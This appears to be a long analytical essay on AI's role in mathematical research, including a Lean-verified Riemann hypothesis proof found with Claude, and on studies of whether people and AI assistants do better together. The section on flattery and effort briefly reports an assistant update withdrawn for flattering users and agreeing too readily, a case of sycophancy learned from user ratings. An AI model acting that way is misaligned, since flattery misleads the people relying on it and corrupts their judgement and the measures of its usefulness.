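In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The search was still useful, because it found papers that a specialist had missed.

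The First Proof challenge of February 2026 made that mistake harder to repeat. A group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research, each with a proof of a few pages, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI first thought that six of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, then withdrew one after experts examined it. If the other five are correct, the model did far better on new research questions than a mediocre student could. But even OpenAI's researchers couldn't tell at once which proofs were right, and the challenge tested only the last stage of research, after someone has found a good question.

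On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that would allow. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who calls the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Fields Medallist Tim Gowers noted the model's use of difficult mathematics created by people, but didn't think any human should get credit for the solution.

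In August, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. It took eleven days. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics and only one line of code, which states the theorem. Teams of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements.

This was an enormous job, but the AI was still a tool, because people had specified exactly what they wanted and a program could check the result.

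OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them and says mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".

### Closing in on the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself makes no sense. The function equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that the real part of every one of these zeros is exactly ½, so that they all lie on one *critical line*.

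The zeros control how evenly prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis twice before. In August, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

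On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found it with Claude over about six weeks. The proof also covers the generalized version, which applies to a wider family of functions. Many other theorems depend on that version.

His starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a simpler, related problem. To limit the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov builds a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so several times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* solutions, then

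$$N\,m\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le\frac{D}{m}$$

If a polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians differentiate the polynomial to show that a zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

Alpöge needed a substitute for repeated zeros. He writes that he was already combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. The substitute came from a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which Alpöge describes as the one line that would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

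Alpöge's note is nearly all the evidence about who did what. Claude compiled the note's timeline of the work, and Alpöge warns that his account of the parts in which Claude was the expert might make no sense. In a New York Times report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces, Steven Strogatz of Cornell also thought Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

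### What the computers checked

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of publishing a proof in English. Lean is a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel works by strict rules, unlike a language model, so one AI isn't checking another's work.

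A valid proof of the wrong statement is worthless, however, and a proof can hide an assumption. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

1. **The statement is right.** It belongs to Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this formal statement the year before, so it wasn't written to suit the proof.
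2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same raw proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of them come with a formal proof, which relies on standard set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

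The checkers also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo independently repeated the work. He found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

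Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Anthropic's share sale was close, so the company stood to gain from a spectacular result. But anyone can rerun these checks without having to trust the company, which makes this much better evidence about AI's ability than most of what AI companies report about their own models.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking it the next day, and six kernels accepted it. News reports had emphasized a 250,000-page written version, but Alpöge later said he had been joking about it, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Neither the line count nor the page count is a good guide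 to how complicated the idea is.

As of early December, explaining the proof is the main unfinished work. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still rests on 13 statements that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI wrote much of two other expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and that nobody has independently reviewed them in full. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says it strips away the computational detail to show the central mechanism.

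On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to other zeta functions. The extension relies on three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't accepted the proof either. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026)). So it can't award the prize before the end of 2028.

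### Steps or a slope

| Date | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 finds existing solutions to ten Erdős problems | Mistook them for new ones |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's model probably answers five of ten First Proof questions | Chose the questions and judged the answers |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Created the mathematics it drew on |
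| August 2026 | Claude formalises Fermat's Last Theorem | Stated the goal and commented on priorities |
| August 2026 | Claude puts two-thirds of the zeta zeros on the critical line | Asked for a full proof, then examined the result |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts | Published them under the company's name |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Chose the approach and guided the early work |

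The order of the first three rows supports the gradual view. AI first found papers, then answered short research questions, and later settled a famous one. Tao's comments from 2023 and 2024 describe even weaker versions of the same abilities.

A list of solved problems makes progress look more sudden than it is, as exact-match scoring does, because a theorem is either proved or not. Publication adds to the effect, since many results can come out at once. Everyone else learned of hundreds of OpenAI's results on one October day, but OpenAI must have found them over more than one day.

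The three results on the zeta function, which go from two-thirds of the zeros to a fixed gap to the whole hypothesis, probably don't show gradual progress, because they come from different lines of attack. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many familiar ideas, whereas Alpöge and Claude's proof looked completely different at first glance. He had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann result proved in his lifetime, and called Alpöge and Claude's "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

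Some old problems are closer to a solution than anyone realizes, though, so experts' shock doesn't measure AI's ability. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) uses two older papers to give a new proof of a bound like Claude's August result, and asks whether someone could have combined the papers' methods 26 years before Claude. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had also spent almost 12 years on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He released his unfinished draft on the same day as Alpöge. If the draft holds up, one person working alone could prove the hypothesis, and AI's achievement was mainly its speed.

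Faster checking may explain much of the speed-up. Suppose a mathematician would need 1,000 hours to find a proof and 100 hours to read an AI's attempt. By the break-even formula, the attempt is worth reading if the AI is right at least 10% of the time. If the AI can also write the proof in Lean, and checking that takes her one hour, the threshold falls to 0.1%. This ignores the cost of running the AI. A smooth improvement in formalisation could therefore make attempts on very hard problems worthwhile quite suddenly. The dates fit, since Tao's report of tasks finished in hours and the formalisation of Fermat's theorem both came shortly before the autumn's results. But the unit distance result came in May without this help, so faster checking can't be the whole explanation.

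### Was partnership a brief stage?

Alpöge's remark that Claude outpaced him suggests that AI went from student to collaborator to something better than its collaborator, and that the collaborator stage lasted a few weeks. Chess is a precedent, since chess programs no longer need human partners. Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, is "quite confident" that AI will very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do.

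However, AI didn't steadily need less human help. Nobody credits a human with the unit distance solution in May, but Quanta Magazine observes that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. The Riemann problem was the harder of the two, so people may keep shifting their work with AI to whatever it can't yet do alone.

Yu Deng, another of the year's Fields Medallists, expects something similar. According to Understanding AI, he predicted at a press conference during the July congress that mathematicians will supply new theories and frameworks while AI handles some of the technical details, and that people will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI gets stronger. Tsimerman answers that people also said AI would never do contest mathematics, and then that it would never do research.

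Deng's view depends on people remaining better at something, and the Riemann project gives it limited support. Alpöge's contribution was to see that ideas from one setting might work in another, which is close to the theory-building that Deng reserves for humans. But this took unusual expertise, and even he couldn't keep up with Claude to the end. MeteoWeb reports that he has since had to work through Claude's steps to catch up, so that he can teach them in seminars. A typical mathematician might have stopped being able to contribute much earlier.

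### Proofs that nobody understands

The main objection to calling this shared thinking is that very little of the thinking was shared. One of Collins and colleagues' criteria is being able to understand one's partner, and Claude failed it on the Riemann proof, at least at first. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch of the argument read as though an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

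Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did, and compared it to strip-mining a landscape. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him and connects his remark to a 1994 essay by William Thurston. Thurston held that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly, regardless of how many theorems they produce, so by his standard a proof that nobody can follow is unfinished.

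One reply is that understanding can come later. Sernau's version appeared within a week and Holtz's note within two. Tao himself argued in a lecture at the summer's International Congress of Mathematicians that the field should care less about who proves something first and more about what he calls "digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof for it. A proof can be worth having even when people have barely begun to digest it. After AI helped Alpöge find an object that a 1996 paper had declared impossible, the mathematician Engel told Quanta Magazine that without that help, "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer".

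This reply is reasonable, but it means the shared thinking comes afterwards. Shorter code is also not the same as an explanation. A better test is whether number theorists who weren't involved can use the proof's ideas on another problem without asking Claude.

Mathematicians who use assistants every day reply that most of their work with AI looks nothing like the Riemann proof. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of them at the July congress, and many used AI to learn about unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they would help him. Now AI points him to the results he needs, and he reads those with more focus. As part of a larger project, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got ChatGPT to construct an example that would have been very hard to find otherwise.

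These people understand what they get from AI because they fit it into their own work. But much of the time they use it as a tool, and some of them describe it that way themselves. Neckrasov pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and uses it more aggressively than anyone else in the article, yet he starts with his own picture of the project and wants the AI to work on his ideas, not replace them. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon says people feel less threatened by AI when they think of it as a powerful search engine. The interviews took place before the autumn's results, so some of those mathematicians may have changed their minds since.

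Helping someone decide what to read affects what they think about, so the line between tool and partner isn't sharp here. The daily uses are good evidence that assistants can support human understanding, but they don't resolve the complaint about proofs that people don't yet understand.

### Grading the forecast

| Tao's words | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI "integrated with" proof checkers, search and symbolic software | Claude's biggest results came with Lean proofs, and mathematicians routinely use AI to search the literature | Mostly met |
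| "2026-level AI" | The major results arrived between May and November | Met |
| "when used properly" | He gave no standard for proper use | Too vague to grade |
| "trustworthy" | People can trust formally checked proofs, but not an assistant's unchecked word | Partly met |
| "co-author in mathematical research" | AI contributed as much as a co-author would, but can't take responsibility | Met for contribution only |
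| "in many other fields as well" | Few fields have anything like Lean | Not shown by these results |

The phrase "when used properly" makes the forecast hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on the user. A fairer version would specify the conditions in advance. For example, people should check that the AI has proved the right statement, an independent program should accept the proof, and someone should be able to explain it. The Riemann proof met the first two conditions within a day or so, and people are still working on the third.

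"Trustworthy" is the most doubtful part. Mathematicians will often accept that a lemma is true because a co-author they trust says he has checked it. With AI, they mostly trust Lean and the people who vetted the statement. The assistants themselves show some signs of better judgement. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of its August result on the zeta zeros and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. But this is a single example that the company chose to publish, so it doesn't settle Tao's complaint about confidence.

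Whether AI can be a co-author depends on what authorship involves. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. David Holmes, who helped to write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always combined several things, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and being embarrassed by mistakes. AI can now do the first two. Companies disagree on how to credit it, with Anthropic listing Claude as an author and OpenAI signing papers as a company.

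Ordinary mathematicians are adapting too. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI. A new preprint server, Hexagon, requires contributors to declare how much of a paper AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

Tao was right about the date and the role, and probably too optimistic about trust. He also greatly underestimated how hard a problem such a co-author could help with. In October 2026, he guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but it came the following month.

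His last clause, about many other fields, remains the hardest to satisfy. Mathematicians could accept Claude's proof before anyone understood it because a program could check every step. The analyst has no such program to check whether her customers are really leaving because of the age of their contracts.

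## Whether people and assistants think better together

Few fields have anything like a proof checker, but researchers have still measured, in more than a hundred experiments, whether a person and an assistant do better together than either does alone. Most of these experiments used AI that is now several years old.

### Two tests of joint work

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two outcomes. *Human augmentation* means that a person does better with AI than without it. *Human–AI synergy* means that the two together do better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. With *H*, *A* and *J* for the scores of the person, the AI and the pair,

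$$\text{augmentation: } J>H\qquad\qquad\text{synergy: } J>\max(H,A)$$

Suppose the analyst correctly predicts 60% of customer departures, an assistant predicts 80%, and the two together predict 75%. The help improves her result by 15 percentage points, but her firm would get better predictions by using the assistant alone.

A tool only has to pass the first test. Synergy is closer to what people expect of a partner, but it doesn't prove partnership, since a novelist with a spellchecker also does better than either alone. People can also be thinking partners without synergy. A chess master can think through a position with a pupil, who may learn a lot, even if the master would have found a better move alone.

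Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both outcomes. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 4 points worse |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points better |

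Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent, exactly one of them is right about 48% of the time on the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases. The AI was right in 69% of them, so people would have done better by always following it. On the birds, by the same calculation, people chose correctly in about 86% of such cases, but would have been right in only 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

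### A hundred older experiments

The bird and review tasks come from a much larger collection. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 results. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

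| What they compared the pair with | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
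| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows give reason to doubt that better models will make better partners. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, those tasks move from the row with a gain to the row with a loss, unless people also find better ways of working with it.

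These experiments are limited evidence about today's assistants. All of them came out between January 2020 and June 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only seven months before the end of that period. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. About 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options, such as real or fake. The analyst's conversation about why customers leave is closer to the creation tasks. Pairs did better on those. That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

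The individual results also varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. They left out work that a person or an AI can't do at all without the other, where a partnership might be most useful.

### A working day at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested a modern assistant on real work. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

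Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people working alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. AI also partly substituted for a colleague from another department. Without AI, researchers working alone proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more market-focused ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

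Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can work as a teammate rather than just a tool. But nobody had GPT-4 do the task alone, so their study only tests whether AI improves people's work. The programmers' trials had the same limitation. It matters here because many participants submitted text that was over three-quarters AI writing, almost unchanged. They may have steered GPT-4 skilfully through many prompts, but it might have scored nearly as well on its own with one good prompt. The groups with AI also got an extra hour of training in how to use it for this kind of task.

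The best evidence that a second person still helped when AI was available comes from the top proposals. Pairs with AI had about a 15% chance of ranking in the top tenth, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI and 6% for individuals without it. However, the difference between the two AI groups fell just short of statistical significance.

### Skill alone and skill with an assistant

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) comes closer to the full test. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who had answered questions both alone and with AI. Their statistical model adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and gives each person two scores, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI.

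Riedl and Weidmann report that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and working with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Alone, GPT-4o got 71% of questions right and Llama got 39%, while people working with Llama got 78%. This implies that people got about 55% alone and about 84% with GPT-4o. Both combinations therefore did better than either the people or the model alone, beating the stronger of the two by roughly 13 points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama.

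The two models were 32 points apart on their own but only about six points apart when working with people. A large improvement from one assistant to the next could therefore show up as only a modest improvement in what people achieve with it. People can make up for a weak model's mistakes, for instance by noticing a silly answer and asking again, and a strong model makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

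Doing well with AI also depended on a different skill from doing well alone. People who were better at working out what others know and think, which psychologists call *theory of mind*, got better results with AI but not without it. The quality of the AI's answers also varied with how much a person was taking its perspective at that moment. Collins and colleagues ask whether the assistant understands the person. These results suggest that it also matters whether the person understands the assistant, so two people with the same assistant might reasonably disagree about whether it is a partner.

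The size of the gain depends on how well the AI was set up to work alone, since a poor prompt would lower its solo score and make the pair look better by comparison. The gain would also shrink with a better model, because if an assistant gets 95% of the questions right alone, a person can add at most five percentage points.

None of this work used a model from 2026, although *The Cybernetic Teammate* appeared in a journal that June. No comparable experiment yet seems to have measured people alone, current assistants alone, and both together, and such an experiment would need much harder questions.

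### Freestyle chess

In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with engines they drew 3–3. The engines evened out one difference between the players, since neither was likely to miss a short tactical trick.

In *freestyle* chess, players could consult any engines, books or colleagues. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov later wrote that even Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, had been no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. He credited the amateurs' success to their skill in getting their computers to analyze the right positions deeply.

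That synergy didn't last. Engines kept improving, and by 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had followed freestyle chess closely, was asking whether the human contribution was about to disappear. Today, a person who overrules a leading engine will usually choose a worse move. Large freestyle events became rare, so there is no clear record of when people stopped adding anything.

### A beginning and an end

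The calculation for birds and hotel reviews also shows why a partnership might last only for a time. Let *h* be the chance that the person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is. When exactly one of them is right, the person picks the right answer with probability *q*. If their mistakes are independent, the pair is right with probability

$$J=ha+q\,\big[h(1-a)+a(1-h)\big]$$

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the part in brackets covers those where only one is. Suppose the analyst is right 80% of the time and settles 75% of these disagreements correctly.

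| AI alone | Together | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 2.5 points worse |
| 60% | 81% | 1 point better |
| 70% | 84.5% | 4.5 points better |
| 80% | 88% | 8 points better |
| 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 points better |
| 98% | 94.3% | 3.7 points worse |

Between about 57% and 92%, they do better together. Below that range, the assistant misleads her more often than it corrects her, and above it, she overrules the assistant too often when it is right. If the assistant gained five points every six months, it would take about three and a half years to cross this range, and the benefit would grow and fade so gradually that she might not notice when it began or ended.

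The gain could also start or end suddenly. A single update that took the assistant from 85% to 95% would turn a gain of almost five points into a loss of almost two. The gain could start just as suddenly if her employer banned assistants until they reached 80%.

Her judgement also affects how long the period lasts. If she settled 90% of disagreements correctly, she and the assistant would do better together from about 31% to 97%. But if Vaccaro and colleagues are right that people's judgement is worse when the AI is better than they are, *q* will fall as the assistant improves, and the period will end sooner than the table implies. Alpöge's account of being outpaced by Claude within weeks is consistent with a short period.

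Chess may be a misleading guide to how the interval ends, because everyone in chess agrees on what counts as winning. The analyst's firm might rather lose some customers than cut its prices. An assistant could be better than her at every calculation and still need to be told this. So the interval could end for finding out why customers left but continue for deciding what to do about it.

### Asking and doing

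Most people use assistants without anyone measuring the joint result, but the companies do record what people ask for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a model sort about 1.1 million messages from personal accounts into three groups:

- **Asking** is seeking information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan.
- **Doing** is requesting a finished piece of work, such as a more formal version of an email.
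- **Expressing** is neither, as when someone shares a feeling or says hello.

In July 2024, asking and doing each accounted for roughly 46%. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%, with expressing making up the rest. Chatterji and colleagues connect this to a distinction in economics between AI that produces output as a co-worker and AI that gives advice as a co-pilot. They think much of ChatGPT's value comes from helping people make decisions.

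The shift from "doing" to "asking" was gradual, over a year, and it is only weak evidence of a move towards partnership. Asking includes questions a search engine could answer, such as "Who was president after Lincoln?" Messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of the total over about the same period, while practical guidance, which includes tailored advice and brainstorming, stayed near 29%. Some programming had probably moved to other products, which would have lowered the share of doing.

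People used ChatGPT differently for work, where doing made up about 56% of messages and asking 35%. Since the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% in a year, part of the overall shift may have come from people bringing more of their personal questions to ChatGPT. Total use grew almost sixfold, so the number of doing messages more than quadrupled even as their share fell.

### Augmentation and automation in Claude

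The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations by how the work is divided. Anthropic (2026) describes five types. Two count as *automation*: directive use, in which the person hands over a task, and feedback loops, in which she only sends back corrections such as "make it more casual". The other three count as *augmentation*, and cover working on a task in turns, having Claude check one's own work, and learning. (Augmentation here describes a style of use. It doesn't mean that anyone showed the person did better, as it does for Vaccaro and colleagues.)

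| Edition | Augmentation in Claude's chat product |
|---|---|
| First edition, 2025 | 57% |
| September 2025 | About 50% |
| January 2026, with data from November 2025 | 52% |
| March 2026, with data from February 2026 | 53% |

The first figure comes from a catalogue's summary of work by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, the second from Anthropic's September report, and the last two from PPC Land, a marketing news site. The figures show a modest fall and a partial recovery, with no sudden change. The November data come from just before the release of Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026), so the last two rows fall on either side of the winter that programmers remember as a turning point. Between those rows, the share moved by one percentage point.

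Something may still have changed, because the work was moving elsewhere. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to the chat product, do half of them together with Claude and hand over the other half. If ten of the handed-over tasks move to Claude Code, augmentation's share of chat rises from 50% to 56% without anyone working differently. Anthropic reports that coding did keep moving out of chat. The figures for its API, through which companies build Claude into their own software, are even harder to interpret. Automation made up 77% of business use of the API in the September 2025 report and had dropped sharply by February. But Claude Code splits one job into many small requests, which the index counts as separate tasks.

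The index's June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that most use of Claude a year earlier was conversation, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out itself. On a 1 to 5 scale of how much Claude decides on its own, Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than Claude's chat and office products. Most of that gap came from people handing over more of the work on the same kind of task. Writing a blog post typically took 13 rounds with Claude in chat, but only a single human prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain it.

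More experienced users, however, seem to work better with Claude. In the March edition, people who had joined at least six months earlier worked back and forth with Claude more often and gave it fewer bare instructions. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. People may be learning to use Claude as a partner, but it is equally possible that those who got little out of it had left. The success rates also rely on Claude's own assessment of each conversation.

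### Flattery and effort

A thinking partner has to object when someone is wrong, and assistants are known to be weak at this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so a model trained to please them can learn to agree. Measures of satisfaction have the same flaw. Chatterji and colleagues found that good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. They judged interactions by how pleased the user's next message sounded, so successful flattery would have counted as good.

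The Procter & Gamble experiment hints that using AI could make people worse at picking their best idea. Participants wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI and 20% expected by chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's approval may have weakened people's judgement, or that people knew ideas less well when they hadn't fully worked them out themselves. The ideas the AI groups chose were still better, because all five of their ideas were better on average.

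The result fits reduced effort somewhat better than flattery, though the experiment didn't measure effort directly. If flattery had simply made people overconfident, those with AI should have expected their proposals to do better, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to expect a place in the top tenth. They may also have chosen without consulting the AI, in which case its approval at that stage couldn't have affected their choice.

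People's own reports don't settle the question either. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June edition of the Economic Index, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But Anthropic points out that people can feel they are learning while their skills decline.

Designers often have an AI show its confidence or explain its answer to help people judge when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. They recommend deciding in advance which parts of a job the AI does clearly better, and giving it only those. Only three of their 106 experiments had tried this, and the average gain of 0.22 had an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the idea is promising but has very little evidence to support it.

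The choice of ideas at Procter & Gamble suggests another division of labour, in which AI helps produce the options and two people choose between them without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that human teammates naturally introduce friction and dissent. Their participants reported more excitement and less frustration when working with AI, but some of the friction they avoided might have been useful.

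The analyst could write down her own explanation for the departures before she asks the assistant for one, then have it make the best case against hers. Researchers could test this fairly by giving some analysts an assistant instructed to object and others the ordinary version, then checking months later which group's explanations had held up. If they judged the assistants only by which one analysts preferred, the results might well favor the more agreeable one.

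## What forecasts got right and wrong

Tao forecast a working relationship as well as a level of ability, which is unusual. Most AI forecasters predict test scores, or the year in which machines will outdo people at everything. But a few people and companies have predicted when AI would change from tool to partner, and one of the earliest such predictions was made in 1960.

### Partnership as an interim

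*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) drew on the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's attempt in 1957 to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by plotting graphs or converting six sets of measurements to a common scale. Computers could help with such chores, but only if a person foresaw every alternative. Licklider wanted computers that also helped people formulate problems, "turning up flaws in the reasoning" as they went. His distinction is close to the one between a tool and a thinking partner.

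Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to last. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He therefore allowed about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Nobody had the thinking partner that Licklider forecast for 1965. If GPT-4's intelligent questions about a mathematics paper in 2023 count as a beginning, his forecast was 58 years too early. He estimated that the partnership would last between 10 and 500 years, a range so wide that it can hardly be wrong.

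His predicted division of labour has held up better. He expected people to set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. That resembles Claude Code sessions, in which people make most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. But he gave computers a "clearly secondary status" in recognizing patterns and relevance, which doesn't fit Claude's part in the Riemann proof. He also thought people would never store all scientific papers in computer memory. He underestimated what computers could eventually do, although he expected them to think alongside people sooner than they did.

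### Dates from people who build AI

A forecast can be wrong about when a change will happen or about whether it will be gradual or sudden. Suppose someone predicts that assistants will improve steadily and be good enough for the analyst's investigation by 2026. If they improve steadily but take until 2028, only the date was wrong. If they are useless until late 2026 and then suddenly become good, the forecast had the right date but wrongly predicted steady improvement.

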